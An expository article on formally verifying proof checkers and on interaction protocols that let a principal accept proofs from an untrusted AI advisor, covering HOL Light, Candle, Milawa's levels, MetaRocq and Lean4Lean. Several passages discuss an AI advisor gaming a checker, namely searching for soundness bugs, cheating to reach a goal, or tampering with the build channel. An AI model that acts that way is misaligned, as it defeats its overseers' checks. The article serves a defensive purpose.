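# Formal verification of proof checkers and interaction protocols between a principal and an AI advisor

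## Background: accepting advice without trusting the advisor

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts or rejects it. Formally verifying a proof checker means proving, usually with the help of a second program, that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. An interaction protocol is a set of rules for questioning an untrusted party. It can have a similar guarantee, in the form of a theorem that limits how often the questioner accepts a false answer.

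Both kinds of guarantee concern two parties. The principal is the person or organisation that asks for advice and must decide whether to accept it. The advisor is the AI system that answers, which is more capable than the principal and which the principal has no grounds to trust. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives an example from programming. A powerful system can solve every task in some domain, but in a way that nobody can follow. A weaker, trusted system could not have written the code but must still decide whether it meets the task description.

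Judging whether advice sounds right is a poor way to check it. Weak mathematicians used to reveal themselves by writing badly and stressing the wrong things. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, argues in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that AI has made that signal unreliable, because its arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong. The principal needs a test that does not depend on how the advice reads.

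### Checking and finding

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Given 83 and 97, they can check the answer with one multiplication, no matter who supplied the numbers or why.

Formal logic extends this to mathematical statements in general, including statements about what a computer program will do. A formal logic has a grammar that fixes which strings of symbols count as statements, a set of axioms, and a set of rules of inference that fix which statements follow from which. A formal proof is a finite series of steps, each of them an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier steps. Naskrecki, in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, gives about the smallest example there is, a three-line proof that everything equals itself:

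```
prove forall x. x = x
intro x
refl
qed
```

The first line is the specification, the formal statement to be proved, which here says that every object equals itself. The proof starts with `intro x`, which names an arbitrary object x and leaves the goal x = x. Next, `refl` closes the goal by applying the rule that any term equals itself, but there is no theorem yet. The `qed` command sends the program's record of the steps to a separate piece of code, which checks whether the record proves the statement on the first line. A proof with no goals left on the screen can still fail this check if the record has a gap, contains a malformed step, or proves an easier formula.

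Checking a proof takes no insight, because the checker only compares each step with a fixed list of rules. Finding the proof can be much harder. If ten moves are possible at every point, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty steps, and the checker only has to examine the one it receives. For arithmetic, no program can decide in every case whether a proof exists, but checking a given proof in a standard logic always terminates.

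### What the principal has to trust

People seldom write out every elementary step of a formal proof. Instead, they use a proof assistant, a program that helps to build formal proofs, and give it commands called tactics, such as `intro`, which generate the steps. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) distinguishes the proof document, the script of tactics that a person writes, from the proof object, the low-level construction from the rules of the logic. Tactics can be large and sophisticated, and they can contain mistakes. These mistakes do little harm as long as a proof is accepted only by one small component, the kernel, which rejects any bad step a tactic produces.

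A checker is sound if every statement it accepts is true, or at least provable in its logic. A soundness bug is a defect that lets it accept a statement that does not follow. The worst case is a proof of False, the statement that is false by definition, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from False, so the checker can then accept any statement.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee itself does not cover. It includes more than the kernel. According to *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015), the kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant with an especially small core, has about 400 lines of code. The language systems that run such kernels have 15 to 50 megabytes of source code, and they also need C compilers and various libraries. A principal who reads the 400 lines and finds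 no flaws has therefore checked a very small share of what the verdict depends on. A small kernel is still useful because it is short enough to read and to prove things about.

### Two ways to keep the kernel small

There are two classic designs for accepting advice without trusting the advisor. The first is named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it can write out the whole low-level proof for a small independent program to check. Someone who doubts the result can write that program themselves, and then they have to trust only their own checker and the logic, even if they don't trust the supplied proof at all. Paulson sees this as the design's main selling point.

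Once a trusted checker accepts a proof, the proof's source no longer matters. Davis and Myreen point out that the program that searches for proofs could be a huge, fast, unreliable piece of C running on a cluster, and this would not be a problem if the checking program is simple. They had automated solvers in mind, but the description fits an AI advisor at least as well.

The drawback is the size of the proofs. In 1972 the proof assistant Stanford LCF ran on a machine that could address little more than one megabyte of memory, shared by dozens of researchers, and its proof objects easily filled it. For the successor, Edinburgh LCF, the computer scientist Robin Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs, much as a lecturer with a small blackboard erases early steps to make room for later ones.

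Throwing proofs away is safe only if a theorem cannot be produced without a proof. Milner ensured this with the programming language's type system. In the LCF design, theorems are values of a special type, `thm`. The only ready-made values of this type are axioms, and only the rules of inference can return new ones. The function for modus ponens, for example, takes the theorems "p implies q" and "p" and returns the theorem "q", or fails if the inputs do not match. Users can write their own programs on top of these functions, but the language rejects any program that tries to make a `thm` another way. *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle* (Paulson, 2012) quotes the 1979 preface's statement that "all values of type thm must be theorems".

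By default, LCF-style systems leave no certificate that can be checked elsewhere, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel that was running at the time. These systems can log their steps for another prover to replay, but Davis and Myreen found in 2015 that the available methods struggled with proofs of tens of thousands of lines of script.

Paulson, who built the LCF-style assistant Isabelle, objects to the "moral superiority" he sees among advocates of the de Bruijn criterion. He is probably right that the choice between the two approaches hardly matters for mathematicians who check their own work. It matters more for a principal with an untrusted advisor, because an LCF-style proof script is a program that runs alongside the kernel, whereas a proof object is inert data. Running the script is safe only if the host language provides no way to bypass its type system.

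Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, combines the two ideas, since it has a small kernel and can export its proofs as data. Lean (2026) lists a reference kernel written in C++ and independent checkers for the same logic written in Rust and in Lean itself. When two of them disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. That is a fair expectation for coding errors, but a weaker one for a flaw in the logic that every kernel shares or a design mistake that the later kernels copied from the first.

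### One message or many

In a one-shot protocol, the advisor sends a proof and a checker accepts or rejects it. The principal can also question the advisor through an interactive protocol. In the theory of such exchanges, the prover is the untrusted party that argues for a claim, and the verifier is the weaker, trusted party that tests it. The verifier answers each of the prover's messages with a new question, which it may pick at random so that the prover cannot prepare for it.

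In theory, letting the verifier ask questions greatly expands the range of problems a protocol can handle. In Hammond and Adam-Day's comparison, a protocol with a single message from the prover reaches the class NP, roughly the problems whose answers have a short proof that is quick to check. A protocol with one prover and many rounds reaches PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most theorists believe, much more. Interaction may also help where nobody can write a specification. In their programming example, Hammond and Adam-Day assume that turning the task description into a formal statement is impractical, which rules out an ordinary proof checker.

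Interaction also has drawbacks. The verifier accepts a small chance of being fooled, and the transcript convinces only people who believe the questions were unpredictable, whereas a stored proof will still convince a stranger with a different checker ten years later.

### Mistakes and searches

How reliable a proof checker must be depends on whether the advisor merely makes mistakes or looks for flaws in the checker. Suppose that a checker has an obscure defect and wrongly accepts one in a trillion faulty proofs. If the advisor's mistakes are unrelated to the defect and it submits a thousand faulty proofs, the chance that the checker accepts any of them is about one in a billion, which the principal can tolerate. If the advisor instead searches for inputs that the checker wrongly accepts, the one-in-a-trillion rate is no longer a good measure of the risk. The risk then depends on whether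 such an input exists and how much work it takes to find one, and an advisor that can read the checker's source code need not guess at random.

Hammond and Adam-Day make the same distinction in machine learning terms. A verifier trained to minimise its average error will usually decide correctly, but a prover may still be able to fool it with certain pieces of incorrect code. A verifier trained against the worst case must have a low chance of being fooled on every piece of code. Testing and code review mostly provide evidence about average error. Covering the worst case requires an argument about every possible input, which is why researchers prove theorems about checkers.

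The worst case can apply even if the advisor is not malicious. A system that varies its output until something passes will eventually find whatever the checker accepts, and its search does not distinguish a genuine proof from an invalid one that passes because of a defect in the checker. Tao said in Live Science that AIs with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to reach it.

Opinion has shifted on how seriously to take the risk that a proof assistant will mislead its users. Davis and Myreen saw many merits in the pragmatic view that a well-tested prover with a few obscure bugs is still far more reliable than a human reader. In 2022, Paulson considered deliberate misconduct, such as a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides it by tampering with how formulas appear on the screen. He thought that designing a proof assistant to resist such threats smacked of paranoia.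 The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* now distinguishes honest from malicious proofs and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

For everyday work by an honest author, the manual considers the double check mark in the editor sufficient, since it catches unfinished proofs and innocent bugs in tactics. To guard against a seriously malicious proof, the user first writes the statement in a trusted environment. A tool then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the machine, and exports it as data. Outside the sandbox, the tool validates the export, replays it through the kernel, and compares the theorem it proves with the one the user wrote. The sandbox is needed because Lean tactics can perform arbitrary actions when they run. Without it, a hostile library could take over the computer during the build, and no later check could be trusted.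 The manual recommends the full procedure only for high-risk settings such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. This seems slightly inconsistent with its definition of malicious, which includes unreviewed AI proofs, because such proofs now appear outside those settings too.

### What can fail

By late 2026, AI systems deliver machine-checkable proofs that are far too long for anyone to read. One is the 17-million-line proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified in November. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code. Anthropic had asked the post's writer to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The writer's computer ran out of memory while compiling it, and the code compiled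 only on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent. For proofs of this size, the principal has little to rely on besides the result of the machine check.

The Lean Language Reference ends with a list of what a user still has to trust after the strictest check. The entries fall into four groups: the logic, the checker, the statement and the channel.

If the axioms and rules of the logic permit a contradiction, even a flawless checker will accept a proof of False. Davis and Myreen regard ruling this out as perhaps the easiest part of the problem, because many provers use logics that mathematicians have studied for a long time. The checker also fails if its code departs from the logic, or if the compiler, runtime or processor does not execute that code correctly.

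The statement fails if a valid proof proves something other than what the principal meant to ask. This is a particular danger when the proof is about the real world rather than mathematics. Paulson complains that computer security researchers have often formalised their models in a dubious way that favours the result they wanted.

The channel is everything between the advisor, the checker and the principal: the build, the exported file, the sandbox, the display of the verdict and, in an interactive protocol, the messages and their timing. An advisor that cannot get a false proof past the kernel may still be able to influence which file the kernel reads.

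## What has to be proved about a proof checker

A principal who runs a proof checker relies on one inference: the machine reports that it has accepted a proof of a statement, so the statement is true. Davis and Myreen divide the support for this inference into three claims. These concern the logic, the checker's source code, and the runtime, which is the software that executes the code. Let L be the logic, K the source code and M the program as it actually runs. L ⊢ φ means that the statement φ has a proof in L. K(x) = φ means that the source code, given the input x, accepts it as a proof of φ, and M(x) = φ means that the running program does so. For every input and every statement:

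```
Logic      if L ⊢ φ,      then φ is true
Source     if K(x) = φ,   then L ⊢ φ
Runtime    if M(x) = φ,   then K(x) = φ
```

The claims combine from the bottom up. If the machine accepts the input, then the source code would accept it, so a proof of φ exists, so φ is true. If any of these steps is missing, the machine's acceptance no longer guarantees that φ is true.

None of the claims implies that the checker accepts every valid proof, or even that it finishes. Davis and Myreen remark that a checker that accepts no proofs would be safe but not useful.

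### Evidence for each claim

The claim about the logic needs a definition of truth. Davis and Myreen worked on Milawa, a prover whose logic deals with natural numbers, symbols and ordered pairs. They count a formula as valid, written ⊨ φ, under this condition:

```
⊨ φ   exactly when   φ is well formed, and φ evaluates to true
                     for every assignment of values to its variables
```

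The formula x + y = y + x is valid in this sense, but x + y = x is not, because it fails when y is 1. To prove the logic sound, one shows that every axiom is valid and that every rule of inference derives only valid formulas from valid formulas. Every provable formula is then valid, by induction on the length of its proof, so False, which is not valid, has no proof.

Definitions need the same care as axioms. In Milawa it is a theorem that no a equals a + 1. If a user could define a function by f(x) = 1 + f(x), then f(0) would equal 1 + f(0), which contradicts that theorem. Milawa therefore accepts a recursive definition only with a proof that the recursion always ends. Davis and Myreen had to show that this condition guarantees that a function satisfying the equation exists.

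Proving the claim about the source code is an ordinary problem in program verification. It requires giving the programming language a mathematical meaning and then proving that every formula the code accepts as a theorem has a derivation in the logic. Milawa's kernel is 1,700 lines of Lisp, which is short enough for such a proof.

Most developers of provers assume without proof that the runtime works. Davis and Myreen wrote their own Lisp runtime, Jitawa, and verified its machine code. They could then combine all three claims into one theorem, checked by the separate proof assistant HOL4, that Milawa's kernel proves only valid formulas when it runs on Jitawa. The theorem is about a mathematical model of the processor, and no proof can settle whether a physical chip matches that model.

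### Why a prover cannot vouch for itself

A prover that uses any useful logic cannot establish its own soundness, so the principal needs more than one system. This limit follows from the second incompleteness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Under this theorem, a consistent logic cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs and a program can list its axioms.

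Gödel's theorem limits what a checker's logic L can prove about itself. Let □φ be the arithmetical sentence that encodes "φ has a proof in L". L is sound if □φ → φ holds for every φ. When φ is False, this becomes □False → False, which means that False has no proof in L, i.e. that L is consistent. If L could prove its own soundness, it could therefore prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent.

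Martin Löb showed in 1955 that, even for a single statement φ, L can prove its own reliability only if it already proves φ. In symbols, if L proves □φ → φ, where □φ means that φ has a proof in L, then L proves φ. The proof adds "not φ" to L as a new axiom. If L proves □φ → φ, the enlarged logic proves "not □φ", that is, that φ has no proof in L. But φ has no proof in L exactly when "not φ" can be added to L without contradiction. The enlarged logic has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Hence "not φ" contradicts L, which means that L proves φ.

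Every soundness proof for a logic of this kind therefore depends on either a stronger logic or an extra assumption. Milawa's soundness proof uses a stronger logic, the higher-order logic of HOL4. *Towards verified theorem provers*, by Myreen and Davis, explains that HOL4 can prove Milawa's logic sound because that logic is considerably weaker than HOL4's, which can quantify over functions and sets. HOL4 cannot prove its own logic sound without a further assumption.

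Lean's logic is much stronger than Milawa's, and proving it consistent requires a much stronger assumption. According to Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2026), his earlier work *The Type Theory of Lean* showed Lean consistent relative to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus the existence of n inaccessible cardinals for every n. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size that the usual operations of set theory cannot reach from smaller sizes, and ZFC cannot prove that any exist. Most set theorists would be astonished if this assumption led to a contradiction. The proof is valuable because it replaces trust in a fairly new logic with trust in one that many people have studied for decades.

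Self-certification can even count against a prover. A logic of this strength proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, in which case it proves every statement. So if an advisor submitted a valid proof in the principal's logic that the logic is consistent, the proof would show the principal that the logic is inconsistent.

Gödel's theorem does not block the claim about the source code in the same way, because that claim is about what a program does with strings of symbols, not about whether the resulting statements are true. A logic can often prove such a claim about its own checker, and Milawa's chain of increasingly powerful checkers depends on proofs of this sort. But a checker with a defect that lets a proof of False through will also accept a bogus proof that it has no defects. When a hostile advisor supplies the proof, acceptance by the checker under examination is therefore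 no evidence, and the principal needs a different checker. Acceptance is better evidence when an honest person writes the proof, because someone who tries to prove a false claim about the code usually gets stuck at the defect.

### HOL Light and Candle

HOL Light's 400-line kernel was an obvious candidate for verification. Davis and Myreen credit John Harrison with mechanical proofs that its logic is sound and, in a simplified form, that its source code is faithful to that logic. For the second proof, Harrison reasoned about a model of the kernel written in logic rather than the OCaml program itself. The model in the 2006 paper, *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light*, also left out the rules for introducing new definitions, and the proof did not address the OCaml runtime.

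Harrison used HOL Light to verify HOL Light. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL Light can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so each of his two proofs uses a stronger logic than the one it verifies. In the first, ordinary HOL Light proves the soundness of its logic without the axiom that an infinite set exists. In the second, HOL Light with an added axiom that a very large set exists proves the soundness of the full logic. HOL Light itself checked both proofs, so they are better evidence against innocent mistakes than against a deliberate attack.

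Candle (Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Sewell, 2022) fills most of the gaps Harrison left. It is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a dialect of the programming language ML with a verified compiler. A proof checked in HOL4 shows that every theorem exported by Candle's running machine code is valid in higher-order logic. Because HOL4 and HOL Light have essentially the same logic, the proof has to assume that a sufficiently large universe of sets exists. The result also depends on the hardware matching its model and on HOL4 having checked the proof correctly.

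Candle builds on years of earlier work. The first CakeML paper dates from 2014, and Myreen and Davis gave two talks, the first on the Milawa proof and the second on progress towards a verified HOL Light. Of the systems compared here, Candle comes closest to what a principal would want, because its theorem covers the logic, the code and the runtime of a prover with a practical logic. Its main limitation is that an advisor's proof may be written for a different system.

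### MetaRocq

Rocq, formerly called Coq, and Lean use dependent type theory, in which a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the expression's type and compares it with the statement. Types can contain computations, so the comparison may involve calculation. For example, a list of length 2 + 2 has the same type as a list of length 4. Expressions that the theory's rules treat as the same are called definitionally equal. Kernels for such theories are more complicated than HOL Light's, and so are the proofs about them.

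MetaRocq is a type checker for Rocq, written and verified in Rocq. It is proved both sound and complete, meaning that it accepts all correctly typed expressions and no others. According to Carneiro, the soundness proof depends on termination, the property that calculation with well-typed expressions always ends. Proving termination for theories like Rocq's generally requires axioms about as strong as the theory itself, so Gödel's theorem applies here too, and MetaRocq takes termination as an axiom. It also takes as given the guard checker, which tests whether recursive functions are well-founded. This omission is concerning because Carneiro describes guard checking as a past source of soundness bugs.

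MetaRocq still cannot check Rocq's standard library, which uses two features that MetaRocq lacks. These are eta-conversion (the rule that a function f equals the function that takes x to f(x)) and template polymorphism (a way of reusing one type definition at several levels). While trying to prove that unused variables can be dropped from a context, the MetaRocq team also found a bug in Rocq itself.

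### Lean4Lean: what the proof covers

Carneiro built Lean4Lean in the opposite order, first writing a complete checker for Lean 4 in Lean and then proving theorems about it. The checker can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but some of the proofs about it are still missing.

Lean's own record motivated this work. Lean 3 went through its entire release history without a reported soundness bug in its kernel. Lean 4 kept the kernel in C++ but extended it for speed, adding fast arithmetic on large numbers and direct support for more complicated type definitions, and soundness bugs appeared. Carneiro concludes that looking at an older system and resolving to do better is not enough. Testing mostly catches frequent errors with small effects, but soundness bugs tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of.

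The kernel consists of many functions that call one another in circles, which makes them hard to reason about. Carneiro found that cutting the circles at four functions is enough, and stated a specification for each:

| Function | Task | Proved property |
|---|---|---|
| `inferType` | work out the type of an expression e | if it returns α, then e has type α |
| `isDefEqCore` | compare two expressions s and t | if it returns true, s and t are definitionally equal |
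| `whnf` | calculate until the outermost form of e is visible | if it returns e′, then e and e′ are definitionally equal |
| `whnfCore` | the same, without unfolding definitions | the same |

The last three properties hold for well-typed inputs. The proof is by induction on recursion depth, showing that if calls at one depth meet their specifications, calls one level further out do too. The induction needs a depth limit because computation in Lean's type theory does not always terminate. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand constructed an expression in such a theory whose computation never ends. Lean4Lean stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls, a limit high enough to check all of Mathlib.

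These limits do not weaken the soundness claim, because the specifications apply only when a function returns a result, and the checker accepts nothing when it hits an error. But a hostile advisor could exploit them to waste the principal's time, since comparing two expressions can take an astronomical amount of time in the worst case, and Carneiro aimed to handle the projects that people actually write, not adversarial inputs.

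Carneiro describes the main body of the type checker as fully verified along these lines. The largest gap is `addDecl`, the function that adds a new definition or theorem to the environment, which is the set of declarations the kernel has already accepted. The existing proof covers only judgements against a fixed environment, but using a kernel requires adding declarations to the environment.

The proof also does not cover inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, every natural number is either zero or the successor of another. Such types are everywhere in Lean. In July 2026 the official kernel turned out to lack a check in this area, and Lean4Lean, whose code for inductive types is ported from the official kernel, had the same defect. Leonardo de Moura (2026) writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that trying to finish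 this part of the verification would have exposed it.

Lean4Lean deliberately omits the official kernel's ability to compile certain expressions and accept the result of running them. The compiled code may call external functions written in C, and users can replace a function's compiled version with one that does something else. Carneiro calls the general feature "unsound by design", and Mathlib also avoids it.

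The Lean4Lean proof does not cover the runtime. Its theorems are about Lean functions as mathematical objects, but the program a user runs also depends on Lean's compiler and the underlying machine.

### What remains conjectured about Lean

The proofs about the four functions also need facts about Lean's type theory that nobody has yet proved in full. The most important is unique typing, the conjecture that any two types of the same expression are definitionally equal. Related conjectures are that two universes (types whose members are themselves types) are definitionally equal only if their levels are equal, that two function types are definitionally equal only if their inputs and outputs match, and that a universe is never definitionally equal to a function type. Another is that an unused variable in the context doesn't affect whether two expressions are definitionally equal.

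Carneiro still believes unique typing holds but has downgraded it from a theorem to a conjecture, after several years in which it looked settled. In March 2018 Carneiro announced an informal proof in the chat thread *unique typing*. A version appeared in *The Type Theory of Lean*, but one of its technical lemmas was wrong. The proof assigned expressions to numbered layers and required that combining an expression from layer i with one from layer j never give a result above the higher of the two layers, but the result can be as high as layer i + j.

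The problem was still open in September 2026. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026), which translates Lean proofs for another checker, depends on two of the same properties. Its soundness theorem covers a restricted version of Lean, where both properties follow from known results in the absence of eta rules. Work on the full theory continues.

The error does not make Lean unsound, because other routes to the consistency result avoid unique typing. However, Carneiro proved that result for Lean 3, and it does not directly apply to Lean 4, whose new rules change the theory significantly. Work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes. Carneiro also wrote, in the abstract of a January 2026 talk, that the soundness proof has never been formalised. The error in the unique typing proof is a good reason to formalise it.

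### The bug that a failed proof exposed

Every expression in Lean has a small data field of precomputed facts. One of them is a number that shows whether the expression contains variables not bound inside it. If the number is zero, the kernel takes shortcuts that are correct only for expressions without such variables. Carneiro tried to prove that one of these shortcuts preserves definitional equality but could not complete the proof.

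The number is stored in only 20 bits, so an extremely deep expression can overflow it. The code checked for overflow, but the error routine only printed a message and continued with a default value of zero, the worst possible choice because it turned on all the shortcuts. Nobody had noticed the defect through testing. Working backwards from the failed proof, Carneiro found that a variant of it let the kernel treat two different universe levels as equal, which made the kernel unsound.

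Lean's developers fixed the bug by making the program crash on overflow. Carneiro thinks this leaves part of the problem in place. The verification still uses an assumption about the stored number that is false under the definition visible inside Lean, although the crash prevents any running program from reaching a counterexample. Strictly, a theorem that depends on a refutable assumption has no logical force. In practice, the proof is unlikely to succeed only because of the contradiction. A principal should still treat the current theorem as strong evidence from an unfinished proof, not as a guarantee.

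The verification also led to an extra check in Lean4Lean. Both it and the official kernel use fast built-in arithmetic in place of Lean's own definitions of addition and similar functions. Lean4Lean first checks that those definitions satisfy the expected equations, but the official kernel does not. Carneiro considers this omission technically unsound, but it matters only if someone replaces Lean's basic library, and Lean does not support doing that.

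### Independence and speed

Carneiro kept Lean4Lean close to the C++ kernel, with the same steps in the same order. A proof about one is therefore some evidence about the other, but the two are also likely to share mistakes. The Lean Kernel Arena's entry for Lean4Lean warns that it is not really an independent implementation. However, a checker's origin doesn't fully predict which bugs it shares with the official kernel. Lean's release notes describe another soundness bug that affected both the official kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker, but that the developers believe Lean4Lean does not have.

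In Carneiro's benchmarks, Lean4Lean took 21% longer than the official kernel on Lean's own code, 40% longer on an extended standard library called Batteries, and 32% longer on Mathlib with its dependencies (58.8 minutes against 44.5). As of November 28, 2026, the gap on Mathlib was about 20% (40.3 minutes against 33.7) on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers against one another. Lean4Lean accepted none of the site's 97 invalid proofs. It wrongly rejected 7 of the 150 valid ones, which is inconvenient but doesn't let an invalid proof through.

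Carneiro attributes the slowdown mainly to Lean's compiler and the way it represents data. Other causes must also contribute, because con-leche, another checker written in Lean, checks Mathlib in 17 minutes, half the official kernel's time. The fastest entry in the Arena, a Rust program called nano-lean, takes 63 seconds and also accepts none of the invalid proofs. A principal who prefers Lean4Lean for its partial proof of correctness waits about 38 times as long as one who uses nano-lean.

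## Using a trusted checker to certify a faster one

A principal can use a slow, verified checker to certify a fast, unverified one. The principal runs the slow checker once, on a proof that the fast one never approves an unprovable statement. If the slow checker accepts that proof, the principal can use the fast one from then on. Davis (2009), in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, built an entire theorem prover, Milawa, this way. Davis and Myreen later proved its kernel sound.

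The general technique, called reflection, analyses proofs in a second layer of logic and uses the results to justify shortcuts. *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) contrasts it with the LCF approach, which some researchers believed would never be efficient enough for large proofs. Davis concedes that the LCF approach often works well enough, so reflection is most useful when the elementary proofs become too big to build.

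Fast provers trusted without such a proof have a poor record. Milawa is modeled on ACL2, an industrial prover that has no small kernel. Davis lists about forty reasoning errors that ACL2's developers fixed in releases between 1998 and 2009. The errors affected arithmetic, tautology checking and the handling of package names, among other parts.

### The primitive checker

Milawa's original checker is a function called `logic.proofp`, which takes up about 800 lines of the kernel. It treats a proof as a tree of steps. Each step records the rule it uses, the formula it derives, the subproofs that supply its premises, and any extra information the rule needs, such as a substitution. Each rule has a short function that tests whether a step obeys it. The expansion rule, for example, derives "A or B" from B. Its test confirms that the right half of the conclusion matches the subproof's conclusion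 and that A is a well-formed formula. `logic.proofp` accepts a proof if every step passes its test.

This is easy to understand, but it makes proofs very long. Regrouping "A or (B or C)" as "(A or B) or C" is a primitive step, but doing the same with an extra "P or" in front takes 126 steps. Realistic proofs require manipulations like this constantly.

### The switch command and the fidelity claim

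Milawa's kernel reads a list of commands, most of which define a function or submit a theorem with its proof. The `switch` command replaces the current proof checker with a function that the user has defined. From then on, the kernel uses that function to check every proof it receives.

The kernel allows the switch only if the user has already proved a theorem about the new function, and the current checker has accepted the proof. This theorem is the fidelity claim. For a new checker called `new-proofp`, it amounts to this:

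```
for all x, axioms, thms, atbl:
    if    x has the form of a proof, and
          new-proofp(x, axioms, thms, atbl) accepts
    then  there is a p such that
          p has the form of a proof,
          logic.proofp(p, axioms, thms, atbl) accepts, and
          conclusion(p) = conclusion(x)
```

Here x is the proof that the new checker receives. It may use large steps that the original checker would reject. The claim is that whenever the new checker accepts x, there is a proof p, written in primitive steps, that the original checker would accept.

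Without the last line, even a checker that accepted everything would satisfy the claim, because some valid proof p always exists, such as a proof that 0 = 0.

The other three inputs are the system's current axioms, the theorems proved so far, and a table of the known functions with the number of arguments each one takes. The claim covers all possible values of these inputs, so the new checker remains certified when the principal adds definitions later.

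Milawa's logic has no symbol for "there is", so Davis expresses existence with a witness function. Given a formula, this function returns a proof of the formula if there is one, and an unspecified object otherwise. "The formula has a proof" then becomes "the function returns a proof of the formula". No program computes this function, and the kernel stops with an error if anyone tries to run it.

The claim is only that a proof of the conclusion exists, not that the conclusion is true, so Löb's theorem does not prevent the claim from being proved.

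### One derived rule from start to finish

Davis and Myreen illustrate the method with a rule that derives "B or A" from "A or B". It isn't a primitive rule of Milawa, but two primitive rules are enough to obtain it. The propositional schema gives "(not A) or A" for any formula A. The cut rule takes "A or B" and "(not A) or C" and gives "B or C". Choosing A itself for C produces the result:

```
1.  A or B          given
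2.  (not A) or A    propositional schema
3.  B or A          cut, lines 1 and 2
```

The next task is to write a function that carries out this derivation. It takes a proof x of "A or B" and returns a complete primitive proof of "B or A" that contains x. Davis calls such a function a builder.

```
commute-or(x):
    A      :=  left half of the conclusion of x
    line2  :=  propositional-schema(A)
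    return cut(x, line2)
```

The builder is a function in Milawa's own logic, so Milawa can prove theorems about it. In provers such as HOL, the corresponding functions are ML programs outside the logic, and the prover cannot reason about them directly. Davis proves three lemmas about each builder. For `commute-or`, where x must be a proof of a disjunction, they are:

| Lemma | Content |
|---|---|
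| Well-typed | If x has the form of a proof, so does `commute-or(x)`. |
| Relevant | If x concludes "A or B", then `commute-or(x)` concludes "B or A". |
| Faithful | If `logic.proofp` accepts x, it also accepts `commute-or(x)`. |

The proofs of these lemmas use only the matching lemmas for `cut` and `propositional-schema`. By the relevance lemma for `cut`, its result joins the right halves of its two inputs' conclusions. Here those are B and A, so the result is "B or A". Because the proofs don't depend on how `cut` works internally, a builder that calls a hundred others is not much harder to verify than one that calls two, and Davis can replace a builder with a shorter derivation without redoing the proofs that rely on it.

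The Level 2 checker treats the whole derivation as a single step. For a step labelled as a use of this rule, it checks that there is exactly one subproof and no extra information, and that the conclusions of the step and its subproof are disjunctions with the same two halves in opposite order.

To show that the new test is safe, suppose that it accepts a step from "A or B" to "B or A", and that "A or B" has a primitive proof p. Then `commute-or(p)` is a primitive proof of "B or A", because it has the right conclusion by the relevance lemma and the original checker accepts it by the faithfulness lemma. So if the premise is provable, the conclusion is too. Level 2 has 26 new rules of this kind and still accepts every primitive step. Once Davis makes the same argument for each rule, induction over the proof tree proves the fidelity claim for the whole checker.

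The Level 2 checker never runs the builder, which matters only in this argument. In *Milawa*, Moore, who supervised Davis's dissertation, explains that nobody has to generate the primitive proof because Davis has proved that it exists. He adds the qualification "resource constraints aside". Some of these primitive proofs would not fit in the memory of any computer Davis had. In those cases, the principal accepts a statement because a proof of it exists, although the original checker could accept that proof only in principle.

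### Eleven levels

Early in the project, Davis seriously doubted that a primitive proof of even the Level 2 fidelity claim would be small enough to build. The finished proof involved 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 GB on disk. About 80% of the definitions and theorems come from general libraries about lists, arithmetic and logical formulas, not from the new rules.

Davis wanted a checker that could apply all the tactics of an ACL2-style prover. A primitive proof of that checker's fidelity was far too large, and so was a Level 2 proof, so he added intermediate levels. Level 2 checks the fidelity proof for Level 3, Level 3 checks the one for Level 4, and so on up to Level 11. Every fidelity claim refers directly to the original checker, whichever level checks its proof.

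Each new rule had to shorten later proofs a lot, but the level below had to be able to verify it. At Level 6, one attempt to verify the algorithm that splits a goal into cases produced a proof of 78 billion conses, the ordered pairs from which Lisp builds its data. The proof kept repeating the same distinction between cases. After Davis hid that distinction inside a separate function, no proof at that level exceeded 0.8 billion conses.

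To compare the levels, Davis built a proof of the same theorem at each one. The theorem is that Milawa's builder for evaluating expressions produces valid proofs.

| Level | What the level adds | Size (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | primitive rules | could not be built | – |
| 2 | simple propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
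| 4 | groundwork, mostly for clauses | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | assumptions used in rewriting | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | core of case splitting | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | full case-splitting tactic | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | records of rewriting steps | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | unconditional rewriting | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | conditional rewriting | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | all remaining tactics | 27 | 163 |

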